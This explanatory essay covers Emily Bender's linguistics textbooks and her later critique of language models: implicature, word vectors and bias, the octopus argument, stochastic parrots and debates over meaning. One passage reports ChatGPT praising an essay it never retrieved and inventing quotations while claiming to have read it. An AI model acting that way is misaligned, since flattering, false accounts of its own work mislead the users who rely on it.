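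The teacher can cancel the implicature by adding, "in fact all of them did". An entailment can't be cancelled this way, because "All of them passed; in fact some didn't" is a contradiction. So "some" is compatible with "all", and the "not all" meaning comes from how people use "some".

According to vignette 91, listeners can often recognise implicatures without considering anyone's state of mind, so not every implicature belongs to the third level as a guess about private thoughts. One of Bender's examples supports this. When A says "We're all mad, aren't we?" and B replies "Well, some of us", B has publicly disagreed with A. The disagreement lies entirely in the implicature, because B's words, taken literally, are consistent with everyone being mad.

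### Words as lists of numbers

In the logical form above, "garden" is just a label, so the formula doesn't show that a garden is more like a park than a lantern. A *vector representation* captures such similarities by describing a word with a list of numbers computed from the contexts in which it occurs. Vignette 25 presents the underlying idea that people know a word's meaning from the words that appear around it.

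Suppose a program counts how often three words occur near "cup" and near "road". It gets (6, 1) for "tea", (12, 3) for "coffee" and (1, 8) for "lorry". The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

similarity(v, w) = (v · w) ÷ (|v| × |w|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. For "tea" and "coffee" this gives 75 ÷ 75.2, or about 0.997. For "tea" and "lorry" it gives 14 ÷ 49.0, or about 0.29. Dividing by the lengths keeps the higher frequency of "coffee" from affecting the result.

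Counts over whole paragraphs or documents group words on the same topic, while counts over a few neighbouring words group words of similar meaning.

In the tutorial, Bender calls vectors and formal semantics complementary. Logical forms support inference but treat "sofa" and "couch" as unrelated symbols. Vectors capture the similarity between such words and handle new word senses better, but in 2018 she considered combining word vectors into the meaning of a phrase an unsolved problem. She expected combining the two approaches to be valuable. Boleda and Herbelot had described the same division of strengths in *Formal Distributional Semantics* (2016).

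The printed headlines are worded more cautiously. Vignette 26 says only that vectors offer "a different perspective" from formal semantics. Vignette 57 says that the meaning computed for a phrase is highly sensitive to how a program combines the vectors. For example, averaging them discards word order, as bag-of-words models do. Modern language models avoid this particular problem by computing a new vector for each word based on its sentence, including the word order.

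### The restaurant reviews and data statements

Word vectors are learned from the contexts in which words appear, so they pick up human biases from their training texts. Bender gave this point its own heading in the tutorial, though none of the book's headlines mentions bias. Her example came from Speer, a developer of the language resource ConceptNet, who had built a system to predict restaurants' star ratings from the text of their reviews. The system consistently predicted too few stars for Mexican restaurants because it used word vectors trained on general text.

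Speer reproduced the problem with standard components in *How to make a racist AI without really trying* (2017), a tutorial on ConceptNet's blog. The tutorial trains a classifier to tell positive words from negative ones, using a published list of both and ready-made word vectors trained on web pages. The classifier was right on 95% of the words held back from training. A sentence's score is the average of its words' scores, and a higher score means a more positive sentence.

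| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| "Let's go get Italian food" | 2.04 |
| "Let's go get Chinese food" | 1.41 |
| "Let's go get Mexican food" | 0.39 |
| "My name is Emily" | 2.23 |
| "My name is Shaniqua" | −0.47 |

Only one word changes within each group of sentences, so the gaps come entirely from that word's vector. Speer then scored 153 first names from four groups: names typical of white, Black, Hispanic, and Arab or Muslim people. Group membership accounted for about a fifth of the variation in scores, far more than chance would explain. The system is deliberately crude, and even "not happy" would confuse it. But it was highly accurate on held-back words, so a developer could test the classifier, find that it works, and never notice the bias.

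Bender mentioned two remedies. Engineers can alter the vectors to reduce the bias, or they can document the training data so that developers can judge when attitudes learned from it might do harm. For the second remedy, her slides cite an anonymous paper then under review, which became *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, by Bender and Batya Friedman (2018).

A data statement is a description of a collection of language data that explains, among other things, why the collectors chose the texts and which variety of language the texts contain. This goes further than the Bender Rule, since naming the language as English doesn't identify whose English it is. Bender and Friedman are concerned with technology built with data from some populations and used on others. They expect data statements to reduce bias and exclusion, lead to more precise claims about how far results generalise,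 and spare companies public embarrassment.

Developers who read a data statement on Speer's vectors would have learned that the vectors came from general web pages, which is a reason to test them before scoring restaurants, but the statement itself would not have changed any of the scores. Documentation works only if someone writes it and someone else acts on it. In a later paper, McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman looked for ways to improve data statements and get communities to adopt them.

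### A reviewer from applied linguistics

María-José Arrufat-Marqués, an applied linguist at Universitat Jaume I in Spain, reviewed the second book for the LINGUIST List, a mailing list for linguists, in March 2021. Arrufat-Marqués called the book excellent and well documented, found the one-sentence headlines very helpful, and valued its many suggestions for further research.

She complains that parts of the book may be hard for readers who know no computational linguistics, formal logic, NLP or machine learning. The intended readers do know NLP, so the logic is probably the main obstacle for them. She also complains that the book gives semantics, especially formal semantics, more room than pragmatics and even uses it to explain pragmatic matters. She had expected a more social or applied approach.

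The table of contents supports this. The two chapters on compositional semantics (how the meanings of parts combine) take up 19 vignettes, while implicature and dialogue get 8. Social meaning has one vignette and politeness has three, one of which is about using politeness markers to work out who did what. For example, the Japanese sentence *hon-o itadakimashita* ("received a book") has no subject, but its humble verb suggests that the speaker received the book. That is useful to an engineer, but it reduces politeness to a clue about reference, and readers learn much less about what people do to each other by being polite or rude.

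### Testing language models on meaning

The book's examples are easy to turn into tests. A researcher can give a model the teacher's answer "Some of them did" and ask whether all the students passed, then add "in fact all of them did" and ask again. A model that has only learned to associate "some" with "not all" will get the second question wrong. The cousin example can be used the same way. After the negated sentence, the model should still conclude that Kim has a cousin, but not that anyone took an aspirin.

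*BLiMPPI*, the test on which OLMo did little better than guessing in three languages, comes close to testing scope, because "ever" normally has to fall within the scope of a negative or similar expression. But the test only compares the probabilities a model gives to two sentences, so even a perfect score would not show that the model draws the right conclusions from "not".

Asking a model what can be concluded from an utterance gives better evidence, provided that the examples are new, because its training data may include textbook cases such as "Some of them did." In her 2019 talk, Bender said that the language models of the time learned similarities between words, regularities of structure and accidental patterns in test data. Varied examples with matched controls can rule out many of these accidental patterns as explanations for a model's success. A model that still succeeds can identify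 what the people in a conversation have committed to, which is a real and useful ability. The result does not show whether the model commits itself to anything when it answers.

Whether a model's success counts as understanding depends partly on how understanding is defined. *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly* (2022) contrasts three views, which treat understanding as a mapping between form and meaning, as reliability, or as representation. It associates the first with a strict barrier between people and machines, and on that view a higher score is not evidence of understanding. The paper favours the third view and concludes that it was generally wrong to say that models "understand", because the gap between them and people was so large. That judgement was about the models of 2022, and later models could close the gap, which a strict barrier would not allow.

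Bender's claim in the 2019 talk applied only to systems trained on form alone, which she argued won't learn meaning. She listed kinds of training data that do add some meaning: reviews with star ratings, photographs with questions and answers, and voice commands paired with the expected action. Companies now train their assistants on people's ratings of answers, and often on images, as well as on plain text, so an assistant that handles implicature well doesn't clearly refute her claim. To test it, researchers would need a model trained on plain text alone.

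## From the books to the critique of language models, 2020 to 2026

In 2020, Bender turned her claim about systems trained on form alone into a full argument in *Climbing towards NLU*, which she and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, presented at that year's ACL meeting. Google had released the language model BERT in 2018, and Bender recalled in her 2024 talk that researchers kept claiming BERT and similar models "understood" text. She said she argued about this repeatedly on Twitter before writing the paper.

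### The octopus

Bender and Koller start by defining meaning as a relationship between form and something outside language, which they write as a set of pairs:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents, so each member of M pairs an expression with an intent. "It's cold in here" forms one pair with the wish that someone would shut a window and another with a complaint about the heating. A separate relation covers what stays the same from one use to the next:

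C ⊆ E × S

S is the set of standing, or conventional, meanings. Understanding an expression means recovering the speaker's intent from it and its context.

Both relations connect expressions to things that are not expressions, but a language model's training text contains only expressions. Bender and Koller conclude that a model cannot learn either relation from text alone.

They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding patterns in the signals. One day it starts answering A in place of B.

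O handles small talk well. It can answer "What a pretty sunset" with "Reminds me of lava lamps". When A describes a home-made coconut catapult, "Cool idea! Great job!" is a good enough reply. Then a bear chases A, who has only a stick and asks what to do. Bender and Koller took O's answers from GPT-2, a language model released in 2019, which produced "The bear is chasing me!" and "You're not going to get away with this!"

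In *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting*, a lecture at a children's hospital in Toronto, Bender (2023) attributes this failure to O never having learned meaning. She says O's earlier replies worked because A, as an active listener, made sense of them. She also cites research showing that children do not learn a language from television or radio alone, and that they build vocabulary faster when they and a caregiver attend to the same thing. These studies are about how children learn, so they do not show what a very different learner could get from far more text than any child hears.

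### What the second book supplies

Most of the premises have a close match in the book that Bender wrote with Lascarides.

| Step in the 2020 argument | Closest match in the second book |
|---|---|
| Expressions pair with communicative intents | Vignette 4, on meaning in use |
| Standing meaning is a separate relation | Vignette 4, on the meaning of a form |
| Listeners work out the intent from form and context | Vignettes 3 and 14, on commonsense reasoning and coherence |
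| Text alone is not enough to learn either relation | None |

These matches are based on shared concepts. In the 2024 talk, Bender says two ideas make it obvious that language models do not understand. One is that a language is a system of signs, each a pairing of form and meaning, and the other is that people use language as a joint activity. Both books are in the talk's reference list, but she credits the ideas to the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure and the psychologist Herbert Clark, among others.

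The impossibility claim is new. Bender had earlier treated word vectors, which come from text alone, as a complement to formal semantics. That is compatible with the octopus argument, because the octopus could notice that "coconut" and "mango" occur in similar messages without knowing what either one is. But her emphasis had shifted by 2024, when she still granted that words with similar contexts tend to have similar meanings but added that a model of those contexts contains "nothing like understanding". Lascarides did not write the 2020 paper, and nothing in the joint book commits her to the paper's conclusion.

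### Does success count?

Language models of late 2026 would give A sensible advice about the bear. They also write long programs and prove new mathematical theorems. Bender attributed O's failure to its lack of meaning, which is hard to reconcile with the success of later models. One likely reason they can advise A is that people have written a great deal about bears. O could have read about bears too if A and B had discussed them more.

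Under her definition, however, performance alone cannot settle whether a system understands. A system understands if it recovers the speaker's intent, and a good reply is only evidence that it did, since a tourist's phrasebook also contains good replies. The evidence gets stronger as the replies become more varied and specific, because stored phrases can no longer explain them. But Bender and Koller rule out understanding for any system trained only on form, whatever its replies, so no test score could refute their claim. The claim therefore also predicts little about what a model will be able to do.

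In 2023 Bender added a second thought experiment, with the reader in place of the octopus. You are in the National Library of Thailand with unlimited time and excellent food, but no people to talk to. Someone has removed every document with pictures or with writing in another language. Bender asks whether you could learn Thai. She argues that you could do so only with strategies that bring in information from outside the text, such as finding a Thai translation of a book you know well.

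A patient reader could still learn how thousands of Thai words relate to each other. On the conceptual role view of meaning, such connections are a large part of what a word means. Someone who knows that an elm is a tree and that trees are plants knows something about the meaning of "elm", even without having seen one. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) cite the cognitive scientists Piantadosi and Hill, among others, on such connections, and think a language model should in principle be able to acquire them, since it works with connections between words all the time.

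Because this knowledge stays within language, Bender and Koller's definition excludes it. That is a real drawback, since much of the second book is about inferences from one sentence to another. But the book defines those inferences through truth, which depends on the world, so the book doesn't clearly support either side.

### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen's own argument concerns reference, the link between a word and the thing it stands for. If ants in the sand happened to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", they would not have said anything about anyone. But if Luke, a logic student, texted you the same sentence after reading it in a mistaken article, he would have said something false about Peano, because it was Gödel who proved it.

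Luke's one substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel, not Peano. Luke still refers to Peano when he uses the name, because he learned it from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. Similarly, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to beeches when they say "beech", and they can be wrong about which tree they are looking at.

A language model's training text comes from the same community, so its words have a history that connects them to things, whether or not the model has access to that history. For Mandelkern and Linzen, whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model counts as part of the community. They are unconvinced by the usual arguments that it does not, but they do not claim to have proved that the model's words refer.

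Bender and Koller use the octopus to ask whether a model can learn the link between words and things. Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge that they address a different question, whether the link exists. O's word "coconut" might refer to coconuts even if O had no idea what a coconut was, but O would still be unable to help with the catapult.

### Models that learn from more than text

In the Toronto lecture of November 2023, Bender still said that language models "are trained with just form". By then this described ChatGPT poorly, because OpenAI had also trained it on people's judgements of its answers. In her 2019 talk at Google, Bender had accepted star ratings and photographs with questions as data that add some meaning. A rating of an answer shows how well it gave someone what they wanted, so it is evidence about intent.

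Bender argued that learning meaning requires access to the outside world, so that the learner can form guesses about communicative intents and test them. Many current systems have some of this access because they take in images, run programs and receive the results, and get corrections from users. They have much less access than a child has, and it may not be enough, but the 2020 argument cannot show that because it covers only systems that learn from form alone.

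### Readers who supply the coherence

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) shifted the argument's focus from the model to the people who read its output. By Bender's account, Google told Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who worked there, to retract the paper or remove Google employees' names from it, and fired her in December 2020 after she pushed back.

When people read, even something by a stranger, they build a partial picture of the writer, including what the writer believes, intends and expects readers to know. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that people interpret generated text in the same way, although it has no communicative intent behind it, nor any model of the world or of the reader. The coherence they find is therefore "in the eye of the beholder". For example, when researchers gave GPT-3, a 2020 model, questions about the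 Wagner group, a Russian mercenary force, it produced a detailed military biography of the group's leader that read as though someone were passing on knowledge. The paper calls such a system a "stochastic parrot", one that strings together linguistic forms according to their probabilities "without any reference to meaning".

The paper cites Bender and Koller but neither textbook. It still clearly overlaps with the second book, whose example of Bill's safe shows how much of a text's coherence depends on what readers already know. But the book is more moderate. According to vignette 91, listeners can often recognise implicatures without thinking about anyone's state of mind, whereas the paper traces coherence to recognising other people's beliefs and intentions. In the safe example, changing the second sentence also changes which man readers pick out, so they base their interpretation partly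 on the words and don't simply invent it.

The paper doesn't give the evidence its claim about world models needs. It argues from the fact that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. That is a reason to doubt that the language model has communicative intent, but a network might still build some internal model of the world to predict text about it. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out.

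In a footnote, the paper suggests a more practical way to tell communicative intent from software that merely steers a model towards a topic or style, which is to ask whether the system, or the organisation that runs it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. This accountability resembles the public commitments in Bender's 2018 slides. A company could therefore offer a remedy without changing the model, by agreeing to be accountable for its chatbot's answers.

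### Can meaningless text be false?

In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) see good reasons to doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions. But they hold that chatbots' sentences have their ordinary meanings, because human language also relies heavily on social conventions and fairly mechanical processing. What people say can also differ from what they had in mind.

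Their main example is a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025. She asked ChatGPT to help choose essays to send to a literary agent. It promised to read and judge them "the same way an editor or agent would", then praised an essay it had not retrieved and quoted lines she had never written. Stone and Stojnić point out that we can call these statements false, or the praise flattery, only if the sentences have meanings.

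This matters for Bender because she too warns that generated text misleads people. Her own distinction offers a partial answer. Standing meanings belong to English, so an English sentence has one no matter what produced it, and the octopus argument is only that the model hasn't learned it. But standing meaning doesn't determine that "them" in ChatGPT's promise referred to Guinzburg's essays. Stone and Stojnić also find real coherence in the conversation, with answers that fit questions and causes that explain effects. They cite the theory of Asher and Lascarides, among others, to support this.

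*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues for the opposite conclusion, that language models' outputs mean nothing, because speakers' intentions determine what an expression means on a particular occasion and the models have no such intentions. The paper goes further than the second book, which allows a form to have a meaning apart from any one occasion. The paper's argument also relies partly on the premise that the models learn only from text, which is no longer true of the leading ones.

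Stone and Stojnić have the better argument about whether a model's sentences have meaning. Bender could accept it and keep most of her practical criticism, since they insist that calling output meaningful does not mean endorsing it. But she would have to give up the stronger wording of the parrots paper, which describes one side of the conversation as having no meaning.

### Concerns that come from elsewhere

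Much of the parrots paper does not depend on a theory of meaning. In an interview, Weights & Biases' *Emily M. Bender — Language Models and Linguistics*, Bender says that seven people with different expertise put the survey together in about a month. Its concerns include:

- the environmental cost of training large models, which mostly falls on people who do not benefit from them
- the financial cost, which shuts out poorer researchers and limits which languages benefit
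- the possibility that someone could extract personal information from a model's training data
- the use of generated text to fill extremist message boards.

Neither textbook provides grounds for these, apart from the first book's general concern with neglected languages.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" draws partly on Bender's earlier work on vector biases and data statements when it discusses training data, but its evidence is mostly social, of a kind that textbooks on syntax and semantics do not teach engineers to look for. GPT-2's training data came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Developers of another data set threw out every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, which also removes pages where gay and transgender people write about their own lives.

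In her Toronto lecture, Bender combined the two kinds of concern in one checklist for doctors. She accepted generated text if its fluency would not mislead anyone and either only the form mattered or someone could efficiently check all of the content. These conditions follow from the distinction between form and intent. She also required privacy, fair labour practices and a model built without stolen data. These would matter just as much if the model understood every word. On this basis, she rejected chatbots that answer patients' medical questions but saw a possible use for a chat interface to a database that experts had already checked.

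### A quarrel over what the field is for

In *ACL Is Not an AI Conference*, her presidential address to the association in Bangkok, Bender (2024) returned to her older argument about linguistics in NLP. In her view, researchers in the field ask how languages differ and how well a technique works for a given purpose, while people in "AI" ask how to build thinking machines. She blames the second kind of question for unmanageably large data sets and for reviewers who dismiss careful work on one language. She recommends both textbooks under the heading of knowledge about how languages work. This is the clearest documented link between the books and her criticism of AI, though she recommends them as guides to good research practice, not as proof that models lack understanding.

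In *ACL is not an AI Conference (?)*, NLP researcher Yoav Goldberg (2024) agrees that ACL is not an AI conference, but objects that Bender's picture of AI, with its billionaires and its talk of merging with machines, does not match what academic AI researchers do. He also defends large data sets, because scale plainly helps and researchers can build better tools to inspect the data. His best point is that reasoning is part of language, since people need it to form and recognise communicative intents. The vignette on commonsense reasoning in Bender's own textbook supports him. If understanding depends on reasoning, research on reasoning belongs in NLP, even for someone who dislikes the phrase "thinking machines".

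Goldberg reframes "knowledge of how languages work" as knowledge of one's domain, which he considers good practice in any science. This makes the advice less distinctive, but it is still sound. The Turkish agreement test is an example of what can go wrong without such knowledge.

The computational linguist David Mortensen wrote another reply, ChangeLing Lab's *Is ACL an AI (or NLP or CL) Conference?*. He considers "AI" a marketing term, so he thinks a conference can't be about it. He shares Bender's complaint about reviewers. One gave a paper of his a very low score because its machine learning methods were well known, although the paper used them to answer a question about language. But he thinks machine learning conflicts with the tradition of discrete rules and symbols that Bender's hand-built grammars come from, not with linguistics in general. Other linguists have long studied language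 as statistical patterns of use, and they find machine learning a natural tool.

Two years later, in July 2026, Philip Resnik made the same complaint at the ACL meeting, calling the commercial success of language models a "success catastrophe" for computational linguistics. In his summary, published in Language Log's *Phil Resnik's ACL keynote*, he argues that researchers now mostly treat language as a way to get information into and out of AI systems, and that the study of "language as language" has lost its place. Earlier swings between methods corrected themselves, but he thinks this one will not, because the dominant methods need enormous resources. Like Bender's address, the summary includes no counts of papers or reviews. The post also includes a more hopeful comparison from 2021, that the next dominant fashion usually starts in communities that seem marginal at the time.

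### The term "artificial intelligence"

Bender has also spent years criticizing what she calls AI hype, first in Twitter threads and blog posts, then in a podcast with the sociologist Alex Hanna and in their 2025 book, *The AI Con*. In the 2024 talk, she describes part of the method as close reading of how people talk about "AI". Close reading is a linguist's skill, but much of the material comes from outside linguistics.

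*Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026), an article from January, combines history of science with an argument from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould. Bender traces the term to a 1955 funding proposal by John McCarthy and three colleagues for a summer project the following year, and argues that it was a marketing term from the start. It grouped programming languages, neural networks and other topics under one name and set them apart from the rival field of cybernetics. Her objection to the word "intelligence", that it depends on race science and the idea of ranking minds by a single number, comes from Gould.

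Her discussion of generality is closer to her early papers. She accepts "generalisation" when it means that a system works on data its developers did not use, which is the test she demanded for new languages in 2009. She distrusts it when researchers want one algorithm that learns as flexibly as people do, and complains that they treat a very large data set or a varied set of tasks as proof of generality. She had made a similar complaint about "language independent" systems that had hardly been tested on languages other than English.

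Her description of the technology is less convincing. She writes that protein folding, chess, translation and chatbots are "all separate systems", each built for its purpose. Some programs are specialised for protein folding, but a single current model can translate, write software, describe photographs and answer questions about a legal contract. The lack of an agreed definition also doesn't make a term useless. In the first book, Bender tells engineers that there is no universal set of parts of speech. Linguists still find "noun" and "verb" useful as long as they define them.
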